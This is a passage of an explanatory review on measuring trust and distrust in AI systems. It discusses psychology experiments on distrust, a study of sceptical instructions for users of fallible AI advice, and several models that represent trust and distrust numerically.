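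Random assignment would help with the problem of answering habits, because people who tend to give high ratings should be about equally common in both groups. Researchers would still need to ask participants how sure they were, since any explanation could raise both trust and distrust ratings by giving an uninformed person something to judge.

Other results would favour the remaining accounts. If the same participants' trust rose on one questionnaire but not another, or in their ratings but not their behaviour, the studies probably disagree because they measure trust differently. If explanations affected only people who could use them to predict what the program would do next, poor explanations would be a more likely cause. If the effect appeared only when participants could lose their own money, earlier low-stakes experiments would probably have missed it.

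Researchers could also reanalyze experiments they have already run. Anyone who used the full TPA scale and reported a composite score has separate answers to its trust and distrust items. If both trust and distrust rose in experiments where the composite did not change, that would be the first direct support for Peters and Visser's proposal. If neither changed, cancellation could not explain those results, and researchers would have to look at whether the explanations had different effects for right and wrong outputs.

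## Does encouraging distrust help people reject wrong advice?

A good explanation can help someone notice that a particular piece of advice is wrong. It is easier to warn people in advance that some advice will be wrong, as many chatbots do with a notice to check the answers. But when two researchers tested this kind of warning, telling people to be sceptical of an AI's advice did not improve their decisions, even though psychologists have found that distrust can make people think of possibilities they would otherwise miss.

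### Distrust and unexpected answers

In *Encoding under Trust and Distrust*, Schul, Mayo and Burnstein (2004) tested whether distrust changes which associations come to mind. They showed people a word together with a cue for trust or distrust, such as an honest-looking or a shifty-looking face. The word "dark" made people think more readily of "night" when shown with a trust cue, and of "light" when shown with a distrust cue. This happened even though the cue was unrelated to the word and people had no chance to plan a response. The researchers concluded that distrust automatically prompts people to consider what would follow if a message were false.

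Thinking of the opposite helps only if the obvious answer is wrong. In *The value of distrust* (2008), the same researchers predicted that trusting people would do better in ordinary situations and distrustful people in unusual ones. Suppose someone has to use job applicants' motivation and education to predict how well they will perform. Most people expect both to help, so they are slow to learn a rule that more education means worse performance. Two of the three experiments used prediction tasks with usual and unusual rules, and the third used arithmetic puzzles made of matchsticks. Distrust made participants more sensitive to unexpected rules.

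Mayo, Alfasi and Schwarz (2014), in *Distrust and the positive test heuristic*, looked at how people test their own ideas. They used Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which people try to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. Most people guess that each number is two more than the last, and test this with a series that fits, such as 8, 10, 12. When the experimenter says that the series follows the rule, they become surer of their guess. But the rule is only that the numbers increase. To discover this, they need to try a series that doesn't fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 18.

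In the first study, 347 Israelis answered questions about how much they trusted people in general, then attempted the puzzle. Of the least trusting quarter, 69% tried at least one series that broke their own rule, compared with 49% of the most trusting quarter. In the second study, 40 students first looked at a photograph of a trustworthy or untrustworthy face, supposedly for a memory test. The researchers excluded two who had called the trustworthy face deceptive. Twelve of the 20 students who saw the untrustworthy face tried a series that broke their own rule, compared with 3 of the remaining 18 who saw the trustworthy one.

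The evidence that distrust helped people solve the puzzle is weaker. In the first study, the least trusting quarter of participants did not solve it significantly more often than the most trusting quarter. However, 17% of those who tried to disprove their own rule found the right one, compared with 1% of those who didn't. In the second study, 6 of the 20 students who saw the untrustworthy face solved the puzzle, compared with 1 of the 18 others. Mayo and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.052 for this difference, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.09.

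Mayo and colleagues also describe related work. Mayer and Mussweiler (2011) found that distrust led people to use broader categories and come up with more creative solutions, and Posten and Mussweiler (2013) found that it made people focus on differences between things.

These tasks favour distrust because the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Mayo and colleagues accept that distrust may do harm elsewhere, for example in negotiations, where it can lead people to see hidden meanings nobody intended. Advice from a good AI system also differs from Wason's puzzle because the obvious response, accepting the advice, is usually right.

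### Doubting what is true

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020) found that distrust did not make people better at recognising lies. People in a distrustful frame of mind were no less likely to believe a lie, and they judged truth-tellers to be more deceptive than liars. The researchers attribute this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. For instance, someone who thinks that liars fidget may disbelieve an honest person who fidgets because they are nervous.

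*Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, a commentary on these experiments, questions how robust the results are and doubts that false beliefs about liars explain them. But it agrees that distrust makes people worse at recognising honesty. It also describes experiments in which warning people about possible deception made them less inclined to believe what they heard, though they still believed more than they doubted.

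People may have good reason to start out believing. Stel and van Dijk (2021) mention a theory that people without useful clues guess that a message is honest, because most communication is. News may be different, because people seem to doubt too much of it already. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis in which more than 190,000 participants rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, points out that if people are too sceptical, it makes more sense to raise their trust in reliable information than to encourage more doubt.

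It is also unclear how far a distrustful character leads people to reject what they read. In *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with a total of 679 participants. They expected people who trusted others more to judge more statements to be true, but found no significant relationship. This suggests that a person's general level of trust is a poor guide to what they will believe. It does not contradict the experiments with faces, which created momentary distrust.

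Distrust can make people more receptive to advice. In an experiment reported in *Influences of distrust (and trust) on decision making*, people who had just described a time they distrusted someone were more willing to take advice than people who had described a time they trusted someone. Perhaps remembering that things can go wrong made them doubt their own judgement. If so, a warning that made a doctor generally uneasy could lead her to rely more on an AI system.

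Ruth Mayo, who worked on several of the early experiments, has become more cautious about the benefits of distrust. In *Knowledge and Distrust May Go a Long Way*, Mayo (2019) argued that people can reject information spontaneously and that this may protect them from disinformation. In a later review, Mayo (2024) says that distrustful people mostly reject information, but that distrust can also lead them to believe disinformation. According to a Hebrew University press release about the review (2023), this is because distrustful people may embrace false alternative accounts. For example, someone who distrusts a health ministry may believe a rumour because it contradicts the ministry. A person who rejects most of what she is told will also reject some true information.

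Mayo recommends what she calls a Cartesian mindset, in which people consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it. This avoids a bias toward either response, but it helps only if people can tell whether the claim is true.

### Wariness and the ability to spot errors

Signal detection theory distinguishes how well a person can tell right advice from wrong from how readily she accepts advice in general. Suppose a user finds some of an AI system's recommendations more plausible than others. Right recommendations tend to seem more plausible, but some wrong ones seem more plausible than some right ones. She accepts every recommendation that seems plausible enough, so the lower she sets that threshold, the more she accepts.

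Let *H* be the share of right recommendations that she accepts and *F* the share of wrong ones. If plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for both, two numbers describe her decisions:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well she tells right recommendations from wrong ones, and is zero if she can't tell them apart. The criterion *c* measures how cautious she is. It is negative if she is inclined to accept advice and positive if she is inclined to reject it.

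Suppose she receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A warning could affect her in either of two ways.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | *d′* | *c* | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 23 |
| Warier of everything | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 43 |
| Better at spotting errors | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 16 |

Both effects reduce the wrong recommendations she accepts from 10 to about 3, so a researcher who looked only at overreliance would consider them equally good. But if the warning makes her warier of everything, she also rejects 40 right recommendations instead of 13.

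With these figures, becoming warier of every recommendation helps only if fewer than half of them are right. This fits the research on unusual situations, where people do better to doubt the obvious answer. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* makes the same distinction for news, where people may believe false stories because they can't tell them from true ones or because they accept too much. A general warning is a more natural remedy for the second problem than for the first.

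### Sceptical users and a fallible AI

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether a sceptical instruction helps people who receive AI advice. They ran four experiments, with a laboratory and an online version of each of two tasks. The laboratory participants were 61 students, and another 70 people took part online. In one task, participants decided whether images of faces and objects were photographs or AI-generated. In the other, they sorted coloured shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. The three best performers in each setting won money, so mistakes could cost participants a prize.

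All participants first sorted 216 images alone. In a second session, they sorted the same images with advice they believed came from an AI, though the researchers had actually decided at random which pieces of advice would be wrong. The images came in nine blocks of 24. The advice had a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks, 75% in the fourth, 60% in the fifth, 45% in the sixth, and 90% in the last three.

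Before the second session, participants in the neutral group read that the AI was very good at the task but might still make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The sceptical group read the same facts in a different order. They also read that people often find an AI's errors obvious or can sense them intuitively, and were instructed to use the advice but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

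Peters and Scharlau expected the sceptical group to do better, mainly by rejecting more wrong advice. They used signal detection theory to measure how well people sorted the images, not how well they judged the advice. For the photographs, *d′* measures how well someone told real images from fake ones. They calculated *d′* for both sessions and took the difference as the effect of the advice.

| Change in *d′* with advice | Neutral group | Sceptical group |
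|---|---|---|
| All images | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| Images with right advice | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| Images with wrong advice | −0.68 | −0.64 |

The sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice, and the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly clear. They also lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Peters and Scharlau write in their abstract that the instruction worsened performance, but the overall difference was so small that "had little effect" seems a better description. Peters says in Paderborn University's press release *AI study shows* that the instruction had "hardly any influence" on how people used the AI.

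The results also varied between experiments. The sceptical group did better with the shapes in the laboratory and worse with the same shapes online. With the real and fake images, the two groups' results overlapped heavily in both settings.

Peters and Scharlau also report how often each group's final answers agreed with the advice. They don't calculate *d′* and *c* for the advice itself, but their figures allow it if agreement is treated as acceptance.

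| | Neutral group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 46.0% | 44.2% |
| *d′* for the advice | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| *c* for the advice | −0.49 | −0.45 |

The instruction made people very slightly more cautious and hardly changed their ability to tell right advice from wrong. This calculation is rough because it pools everyone's answers and counts people as accepting advice even if they would have given the same answer without it. But the groups also look alike if we count only images where the advice contradicted a person's answer from the first session. On those images, the neutral group switched to the advised answer 74% of the time when it was right and 35% when it was wrong, compared with 74% and 34% for the sceptical group.

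### Why the instruction did not help

Participants may have ignored the instruction, but Peters thinks they probably took it in. Those in the laboratory heard and read it, and those online had to summarise it. He suggests that their experience of the advice, which followed the same pattern in both groups, may have influenced them more than anything they read beforehand.

The design also gave sceptical participants little help in identifying wrong advice. Because the errors were random, nothing about an image indicated that the advice on it was likely to be wrong. Participants could recognise an error only if they already had some idea of the right answer. Instructing them to trust their intuition did not make that intuition more accurate.

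On average, participants' own judgement was worse than the advice. Going by the published counts, they sorted about 66% of the images correctly on their own and 79% with advice. Copying all the advice would have made them right about 80% of the time. So although they rejected more than half of the wrong advice, they lost about as much accuracy by rejecting right advice as they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

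An average participant would have done better to distrust the AI only when it was performing badly. Her own judgement was more reliable than the advice in just two of the nine blocks, when the advice had a 60% and then a 45% chance of being right. If she had copied the AI in the other seven blocks and ignored it in those two, she could have expected to be right about 83% of the time:

(6 × 0.90 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.665) / 9 ≈ 0.83

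Nobody told participants when the advice would get worse, so they would have had to notice it themselves. The instruction applied equally to the two blocks where distrust would have helped and the seven where it would not.

Some participants had good reason to be sceptical throughout. The best of them had a *d′* of 3.86 without advice, equivalent to sorting about 97% of the images correctly. She could have overruled the AI whenever they disagreed, even when it was most accurate. Peters and Scharlau suggest that distrust may help only people with enough expertise to feel it at the right time. They recommend similar experiments with experts, such as doctors judging medical images.

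People did not seem to learn from the bad phase either. Peters and Scharlau had expected them to do better after it than before, because it would make them more alert to errors. Average *d′* was about 2.0 before the bad phase, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 again afterwards.

### What happened to trust and distrust

Participants rated their trust in the advice and their distrust of it five times, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings did not match the phases exactly.

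| Rating | Chance that the advice was right since the last rating | Expected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| After block 2 | 90%, 90% | 5 of 48 |
| After block 4 | 90%, 75% | 8 of 48 |
| After block 6 | 60%, 45% | 23 of 48 |
| After block 8 | 90%, 90% | 5 of 48 |
| After block 9 | 90% | 2 of 24 |

Peters and Scharlau found no clear change at the second rating, but did find one at the third, at the end of the bad phase. They concluded that people need either long exposure to errors or frequent errors before their attitudes change. But the second rating came after only one block of worse advice. By then, participants had seen three or four more errors than in the first two blocks, and may not have recognised all of them.

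The article contradicts itself about the direction of this change. The abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, which would be very surprising. The results and discussion say that trust fell and distrust rose, as the researchers had predicted. Peters's thesis and the press release also say that trust fell and distrust rose, but an earlier conference abstract, *Is a distrust instruction helpful when interacting with a fallible AI?*, says the opposite.

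The published statistics do not resolve the contradiction. In the comparison of the third rating with the first two, the estimate is 0.17 for trust and −0.14 for distrust, which would mean that trust rose and distrust fell. But the estimate for how much participants said they used the advice is also positive, and the article describes that result as a decrease. A mistake in how the researchers coded or reported the comparisons could explain all three signs.

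Trust probably fell, because the discussion, the thesis and the press release all say so and people had just received a lot of bad advice. The researchers' data are online, so anyone could check by comparing the average ratings.

In either case, trust and distrust moved in opposite directions by similar amounts. The one-dimensional view predicts this, but the two-dimensional view also allows it, because worse advice gave people a reason both to trust less and to distrust more, as the videos of badly behaved AI systems did.

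The result is even less informative because trust and distrust were each measured with only one question. Peters and Scharlau note that participants may have answered the distrust question by reversing their answer to the trust question. Someone who had just chosen 5 for trust might have chosen 3 for distrust without considering distrust separately. The researchers conclude that their results neither support nor contradict the two-dimensional view.

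Distrust changed more in the neutral group than in the sceptical group, while trust changed by about the same amount in both. The estimates are too uncertain to establish that the instruction affected the two attitudes differently. If it did, perhaps the sceptical group already expected errors, so finding them changed their distrust less.

Participants with higher trust ratings gained more from right advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice. Those with higher distrust ratings gained less from right advice (−0.26) and lost less from wrong advice. So in these experiments, distrust was associated more with a general reluctance to accept advice than with an ability to spot errors.

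Peters and Scharlau report that trust and distrust did not return to their original levels when the advice improved. They connect this with two earlier findings, that trust is easy to lose and hard to regain, and that distrust is easy to acquire and hard to lose. On a one-dimensional scale, these are the same finding, because any loss of trust is a gain in distrust and vice versa.

### Warnings in chatbots

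Notices in chatbots resemble the sceptical instruction because they tell people to be careful without saying what to be careful about. Peters and Scharlau cite two experiments from 2024 with different results. Metzger and colleagues told people about a chatbot's limitations before they used it, and this did not change their attitudes to its answers. Bo and colleagues kept a disclaimer on the screen while people used a chatbot to learn, and found less overreliance.

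Peters and Scharlau suggest that a constant reminder may work better than a single warning at the start. This is plausible because people forget what they read before a long task. But less overreliance may only mean that people accepted less advice, whether right or wrong.

*The value of distrust* distinguishes focused distrust, which has a particular target, from unfocused distrust, a general feeling that things may not be as they seem. A notice about a chatbot gives distrust a target, but a broad one. Reading that her chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help the medical researcher decide whether to check its verse or its references. A notice that appeared only under references, warning that the chatbot often invents them, would tell her to check the references.

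People can also distrust particular outputs for the wrong reason. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, describes a study of people who used an AI system to judge whether others were lying. The higher the system's confidence that someone had lied, the more they tended to distrust it, which made the final judgements less accurate. The headline attributes this to a reluctance to accuse people of lying. Their distrust depended on how unpleasant it would be to agree with the system, not on how likely it was to be wrong.

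In his thesis, Peters proposes comparing warnings that appear at random with warnings that appear just before an error. Random warnings would show whether reminders help by themselves. If people rejected more wrong advice after the well-timed warnings without rejecting more right advice elsewhere, the timing would have helped them tell right advice from wrong. Outside an experiment, nobody knows exactly when a chatbot is about to make a mistake, but developers can find out which kinds of request produce the most errors and show warnings with those.

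## What could replace the single scale?

To find out whether people distrust the right outputs, researchers need a better measure of distrust than one overall score. Some alternatives change the questionnaire. Others come from computer science, where researchers wanted numbers that software could use to decide whom to trust.

The medical researcher who trusts her chatbot's poems but distrusts its references is a useful test case for all of them. Suppose she has asked it for 50 poems, 45 of which were good, and 50 references, only 10 of which were real.

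### Two scores and a question about ambivalence

The easiest change is to calculate two scores from the existing questions. Scharowski and colleagues recommend that researchers who use the TPA scale report the average of items 6 to 12 as a trust score and the average of items 1 to 5 as a distrust score. They suggest that developers could then respond to low trust by making a system more trustworthy, and to high distrust by removing signs of untrustworthiness.

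If the medical researcher scores 6 for trust and 6.8 for distrust, readers can see her distrust, which they couldn't see from the composite score of 4.0. But they still can't tell from the two scores that her trust concerns verse and her distrust concerns references.

Scharowski and colleagues also suggest sorting users into groups according to whether each score is high or low. This makes results easier to describe but exaggerates small differences. With a cut at the midpoint, someone who scores 4.1 on trust and 3.9 on distrust would be in the opposite group from someone who scores 3.9 on trust and 4.1 on distrust.

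*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* used four such groups from the start. Five people read each Reddit post and chose whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. Of 2,690 posts, the researchers kept the 2,227 on which at least three readers agreed. All five agreed on only a quarter of these, so the four labels are not easy to apply. One post labelled "both" praised ChatGPT's coherent writing but warned of errors when it lacks context or meets something new. Its author may have trusted ChatGPT in some situations and not in others.

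A question about ambivalence could help to separate such people from those who feel torn. Researchers can estimate ambivalence from the two scores they already have, using a formula from research on attitudes called the Griffin index:

*A* = (*T* + *D*) / 2 − |*T* − *D*|

The index is high when trust and distrust are both high and close together. It separates the three chatbot users who all had a composite score of 4.0.

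| | Trust (*T*) | Distrust (*D*) | Ambivalence (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Undecided user | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Experienced user | 6 | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Researchers can instead ask people directly whether they have mixed feelings about the chatbot, much as Moody and colleagues asked students about an online shop. The answers may not match the index. The medical researcher has a high index but may not feel torn, because she knows which jobs to give the chatbot. The patient who believes her doctor's diagnosis but dreads taking the tablets would probably say she has mixed feelings. So someone who reports high trust, high distrust and little ambivalence may be thinking of different tasks when she rates trust and distrust.

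Asking people directly whether they have mixed feelings would not be enough by itself, because people with middling views may also say they do, as students did about the online shop.

### One continuum with marked regions

A single scale can also carry more information if researchers mark what different parts of it mean. In *Can We See It?*, Marsh recalls that he first represented trust for computers as a number from 0 to 1. This left no place for distrust, which he did not regard as a small amount of trust. He settled on a scale from −1 to 1, as in the neutral-zone model, because people can move from trust to distrust and back. Zero means a person lacks the information to judge either way.

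Marsh added a cooperation threshold, the level of trust at which someone is willing to cooperate. In 2005, he and Mark Dibben called the region between zero and this threshold "untrust". A person in this region has some trust in another, but not enough for the task at hand. For example, Marsh's partner trusts him to cook her a curry, but not enough to let him operate on her brain.

He and Dibben also use "mistrust" in an unusual way, to mean any mistaken decision to trust or distrust. A man who trusts a thief to post a letter containing money also mistrusts the thief in this sense.

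Suppose the medical researcher's threshold is 0.5 for both tasks. Her score of 0.8 for verse is in the region of trust, and her score of −0.7 for references is in the region of distrust. If the developers connected the chatbot to a database of real papers, her score for references might rise to 0.3, which is in the region of untrust. She might then start with the chatbot's references but still look them up.

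Marsh places "trust, but verify" in this region too. He thinks someone who has to verify does not have enough trust. But *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* lists the phrase among those used in research that favours two dimensions, where it suggests both high trust and high distrust. Someone who relies on a chatbot and checks its answers therefore fits either model.

The labels also depend on how one defines distrust. Marsh defines it as expecting someone to act against one's interests. Marsh's partner doesn't expect that of him, so she merely untrusts him as a surgeon. But she presumably expects the operation to go very badly, and Lewicki, McAllister and Bies count a confident negative expectation as distrust. The choice of definition also matters for a chatbot, which can invent references without meaning any harm.

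The regions do not solve the midpoint problem. Someone who has never asked for a reference and someone who has asked for 100 and found half of them false could both still be at zero.

### A pair of numbers

In *Gradual Trust and Distrust in Recommender Systems*, Victor, Cornelis and colleagues designed a model that distinguishes people we distrust from people we don't know. It was meant for websites that recommend films or products partly based on how much users trust each other. Suppose Anna asks her friend Ben whether she should follow the film advice of two strangers. Ben distrusts the first and has never heard of the second. If he can answer only with a number from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full trust), he has to give both a 0. Anna then can't tell that she should ignore the first stranger but might ask other friends about the second.

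Victor and colleagues therefore use a pair (*t*, *d*), in which the degree of trust *t* and the degree of distrust *d* each run from 0 to 1. Each corner of the resulting square has a meaning:

| Pair | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Complete trust |
| (0, 1) | Complete distrust |
| (0, 0) | Ignorance |
| (1, 1) | Conflict |

They compare pairs in two ways. One pair expresses at least as much trust as another if its *t* is at least as high and its *d* at least as low. It expresses at least as much knowledge if both numbers are at least as high:

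(*t*₁, *d*₁) ≤ (*t*₂, *d*₂) in trust if *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ and *d*₁ ≥ *d*₂

(*t*₁, *d*₁) ≤ (*t*₂, *d*₂) in knowledge if *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂ and *d*₁ ≤ *d*₂

Some pairs of people can't be ranked by trust. A newcomer to chatbots at (0.1, 0) has less trust than the medical researcher at (0.8, 0.7) but also less distrust, so neither counts as more trusting, although the researcher has more knowledge.

Other researchers had subtracted *d* from *t* to get a final score. Victor and colleagues object that (0.5, 0.2) and (0.3, 0) both become 0.3, although only the first case gives a reason for distrust.

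A pair is particularly useful when people pass opinions on. Suppose the medical researcher's trust in a colleague is 0.8, and the colleague rates the references of an unfamiliar chatbot at (0.1, 0.9). In one of the rules that Victor and colleagues discuss, she multiplies both of the colleague's numbers by her trust in him:

(0.8 × 0.1, 0.8 × 0.9) = (0.08, 0.72)

She now has a strong warning. If he had told her only his degree of trust, she would have heard 0.08, and a colleague who knew almost nothing about the chatbot might have given her the same number.

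There are many rules for passing on and combining pairs, and the choice affects the result. If someone you distrust recommends a stranger, you might ignore the recommendation or take it as a reason to distrust the stranger too. Victor, Cornelis and colleagues later experimented with data from CouchSurfing, a website where travellers find hosts, and found that the rules with the best theoretical properties were not always the most suitable in practice.

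Victor and colleagues say that the actual levels of trust and distrust are complementary, as in a one-dimensional theory, and that a pair in the square represents someone's imperfect knowledge of them. They also assume that each individual is consistent. In their example, conflict arises because one friend says to trust a stranger and another says to distrust him. Someone who believes in a single dimension could accept all of this, even though the square looks like a picture of the two-dimensional conception.

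The model can also make a difference between tasks look like a conflict. Suppose the medical researcher's pair is (0.8, 0) for verse and (0, 0.7) for references. The smallest pair that contains at least as much knowledge as both is (0.8, 0.7). These numbers add up to more than 1, which Victor and colleagues treat as contradictory information. But a chatbot can write good verse and still invent references, so the researcher's two views don't contradict each other. Victor and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only one task, recommending films.

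### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Jøsang (2013), in *Subjective Logic*, describes a model that records how much evidence a person has. An opinion about a statement, such as "this chatbot's next reference will be genuine", consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. If someone has made *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones, then

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

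*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 in each formula is the weight that Jøsang normally gives to a person's starting assumption. That assumption is the base rate *a*, the probability she would use if she had no observations. Her expected value is

*E* = *b* + *a* × *u*

If *a* is 0.5, this gives the same answer as Laplace's rule. The next table shows what happens when favourable and unfavourable observations are equally common.

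| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 of each | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 50 of each | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The expected value is 0.5 every time, so it can't be used to tell a newcomer from someone with 100 observations, but the uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.17 and then to 0.02. Jøsang illustrates the difference with two other probabilities of 0.5. People would naturally have no uncertainty about the chance that a fair coin lands on heads, but a good deal about the chance of life on a planet in a particular solar system.

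The base rate can differ from 0.5. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, about 45% of the references that language models supplied had the title of a real paper. A newcomer who knew this could start from an expected value of 0.45, and her uncertainty would still be 1.

Since *b* and *d* cannot add up to more than 1, nobody can have high levels of both belief and disbelief. If the two are equal, neither can exceed 0.5. Victor and colleagues consider this a flaw, because sources in a large network often contradict each other.

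The model can still represent strong evidence on both sides. One simple measure of conflict, twice the smaller of *b* and *d*, rises in the table from 0 to 0.83 and then to 0.98. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) likewise separates a lack of evidence, which it calls vacuity, from conflict, which it calls dissonance. The model rules out only being confident of both answers at once, which a consistent person couldn't be anyway, so the restriction matters mainly if distrust can be a feeling like the patient's dread.

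The model also needs separate counts for separate tasks. The medical researcher has 45 good results and 5 bad ones for verse, but 10 good and 40 bad for references.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verse | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| References | 0.19 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Both together | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |

The last row would be the same for a chatbot that was right 55% of the time on every task. Subjective logic can distinguish ignorance from mixed evidence, but if researchers combine the tasks before applying it, the result hides her distrust of the references, just as an average does.

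Another difficulty is that a user's attitude can differ from the opinion calculated from counts of good and bad outputs. Nine genuine references and one false one from a chatbot would give a belief of 0.75 and a disbelief of only 0.08. If a journal rejected the user's article because of the false one, she might distrust the chatbot far more than that. Researchers could compare the calculated opinion with the attitude she reports to help them judge whether her distrust is warranted.

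### A single scale for each task or output

All of these models work better when researchers separate the tasks, which raises the question of how much researchers could learn by using an ordinary scale for each task, without the models. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising, coding and proofreading. Trust was highest for coding and summarising, and lowest for entertainment and producing citations. One student said in an interview that he had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but stopped trusting it for more complex work when he looked up its references and found they didn't exist.

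The students also rated their trust in ChatGPT overall. Those who had more confidence in its citations tended to trust it more overall, and nothing else in the survey was as strongly linked to overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch take this as a sign that students relied too readily on a machine they knew to be inaccurate. Another possibility is that students who liked ChatGPT rated everything about it more highly. Either way, an overall rating does not give equal weight to every task, and researchers who collect only that rating can't tell which tasks shaped it.

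The students' scale ran from no trust to complete trust, so it couldn't record distrust. A scale from strong distrust to strong trust would fix this. Also asking people how sure they are of each rating would capture much of what uncertainty adds in Jøsang's model.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* measured general and specific attitudes to AI in searches for health information. Participants answered 11 questions about their trust in AI assistants in general. For each task, they also rated how comfortable they would feel using a language model and using traditional search. The researchers subtracted the second rating from the first.

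This comparison is useful because people usually have to choose between tools. The medical researcher might rate the chatbot 2 out of 5 for finding references and a bibliographic database 5, a difference of −3. But a difference of zero could mean that she is comfortable with both tools or with neither, so researchers should report the original ratings too.

Even a trust rating for one task averages over the AI's outputs. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* distinguishes trust in a particular decision, in a type of interaction, in a type of AI and in AI generally, and notes that researchers may need to measure these at different times. They can ask about AI in general before an experiment starts, but they have to ask about individual references as people read them.

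Ratings of individual outputs have a special advantage because researchers can check whether each reference is genuine and see whether the medical researcher rated the false ones lower. They could then use signal detection measures to separate her ability to spot false references from her general wariness. But having to rate every reference may make her more suspicious.

### The alternatives applied to one user

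The next table shows what researchers would learn about the medical researcher from each method if they asked about the chatbot as a whole and if they asked about each task.

| Method | Her result | What researchers still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 4.0 | That she distrusts anything |
| Trust and distrust scores | 6 and 6.8 | What she trusts and distrusts |
| Two scores and an ambivalence question | 6, 6.8 and little ambivalence | Which tasks are involved |
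| Marsh and Dibben's continuum | About 0 | Whether she has any experience |
| Victor and colleagues' pair | (0.8, 0.7) | Whether her evidence really conflicts |
| Jøsang's model | 0.54, 0.44 and 0.02 | Whether the chatbot is mediocre at everything |
| One scale for each task | 0.8 for verse, −0.7 for references | How much evidence she has |
| One scale for each task, with certainty | The same, and very sure of both | Whether her feelings match her judgement |

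### Questions, participants and interpretation

Using the full TPA for ten tasks would require 120 answers. Asking one question per task would require only 10, but Scharowski and colleagues advise against single questions because researchers have seldom developed and tested them carefully.

Their figures can be used to estimate how much precision a shorter questionnaire would lose. The seven trust items together have a reliability of 0.94. If all seven are equally good, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.69 for one item and about 0.87 for three. Asking three questions about each of ten tasks would take 30 answers, or 40 with a question about certainty for each task.

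Random error makes differences between groups harder to detect, so researchers using a less reliable measure need more participants. Suppose they expect explanations to raise trust by 0.4 standard deviations, roughly the average effect that Atf and Lewis's figures imply. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect, they would need about 100 people in each group with the full trust score, 108 with three items, and 136 with one item.

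Testing several scores also requires more participants, because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If researchers correct for this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests, they need about 120 people in each group to test trust and distrust separately, and about 165 to test ten tasks. These numbers can be lower if each person rates every task and researchers compare each person's own ratings.

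Checking that a questionnaire measures two things takes far more participants than using it. Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of 20 observations for each value the statistical model estimates, and aimed for at least 700 sets of answers in each group. They urge other researchers to check the TPA in their own data before interpreting the scores, but a typical experiment with 100 or 200 participants is too small to do this well.

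Finding people with both high trust and high distrust may be harder still. If they make up 5% of users, researchers would have to survey about 1,000 people to find 50 of them. Researchers could study the same mixture of trust and distrust with fewer people by asking everyone about verse and references separately.

Some results are also hard to interpret. If a new feature raises both trust and distrust, a developer can't tell from the two scores whether it is an improvement. In Victor and colleagues' terms, users have more knowledge, but neither more trust nor less. Ratings of individual outputs give a clearer answer, because researchers can compare the ratings of correct outputs with those of incorrect ones.

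Researchers who have used the TPA can report two scores without collecting new data. For a new study of a chatbot with a few known uses, three questions about each use and one about certainty would probably tell them more. A questionnaire about the whole system is most useful when researchers don't yet know which uses matter. They could then ask anyone with a high distrust score to write down what she had in mind, which would take the medical researcher only one word.
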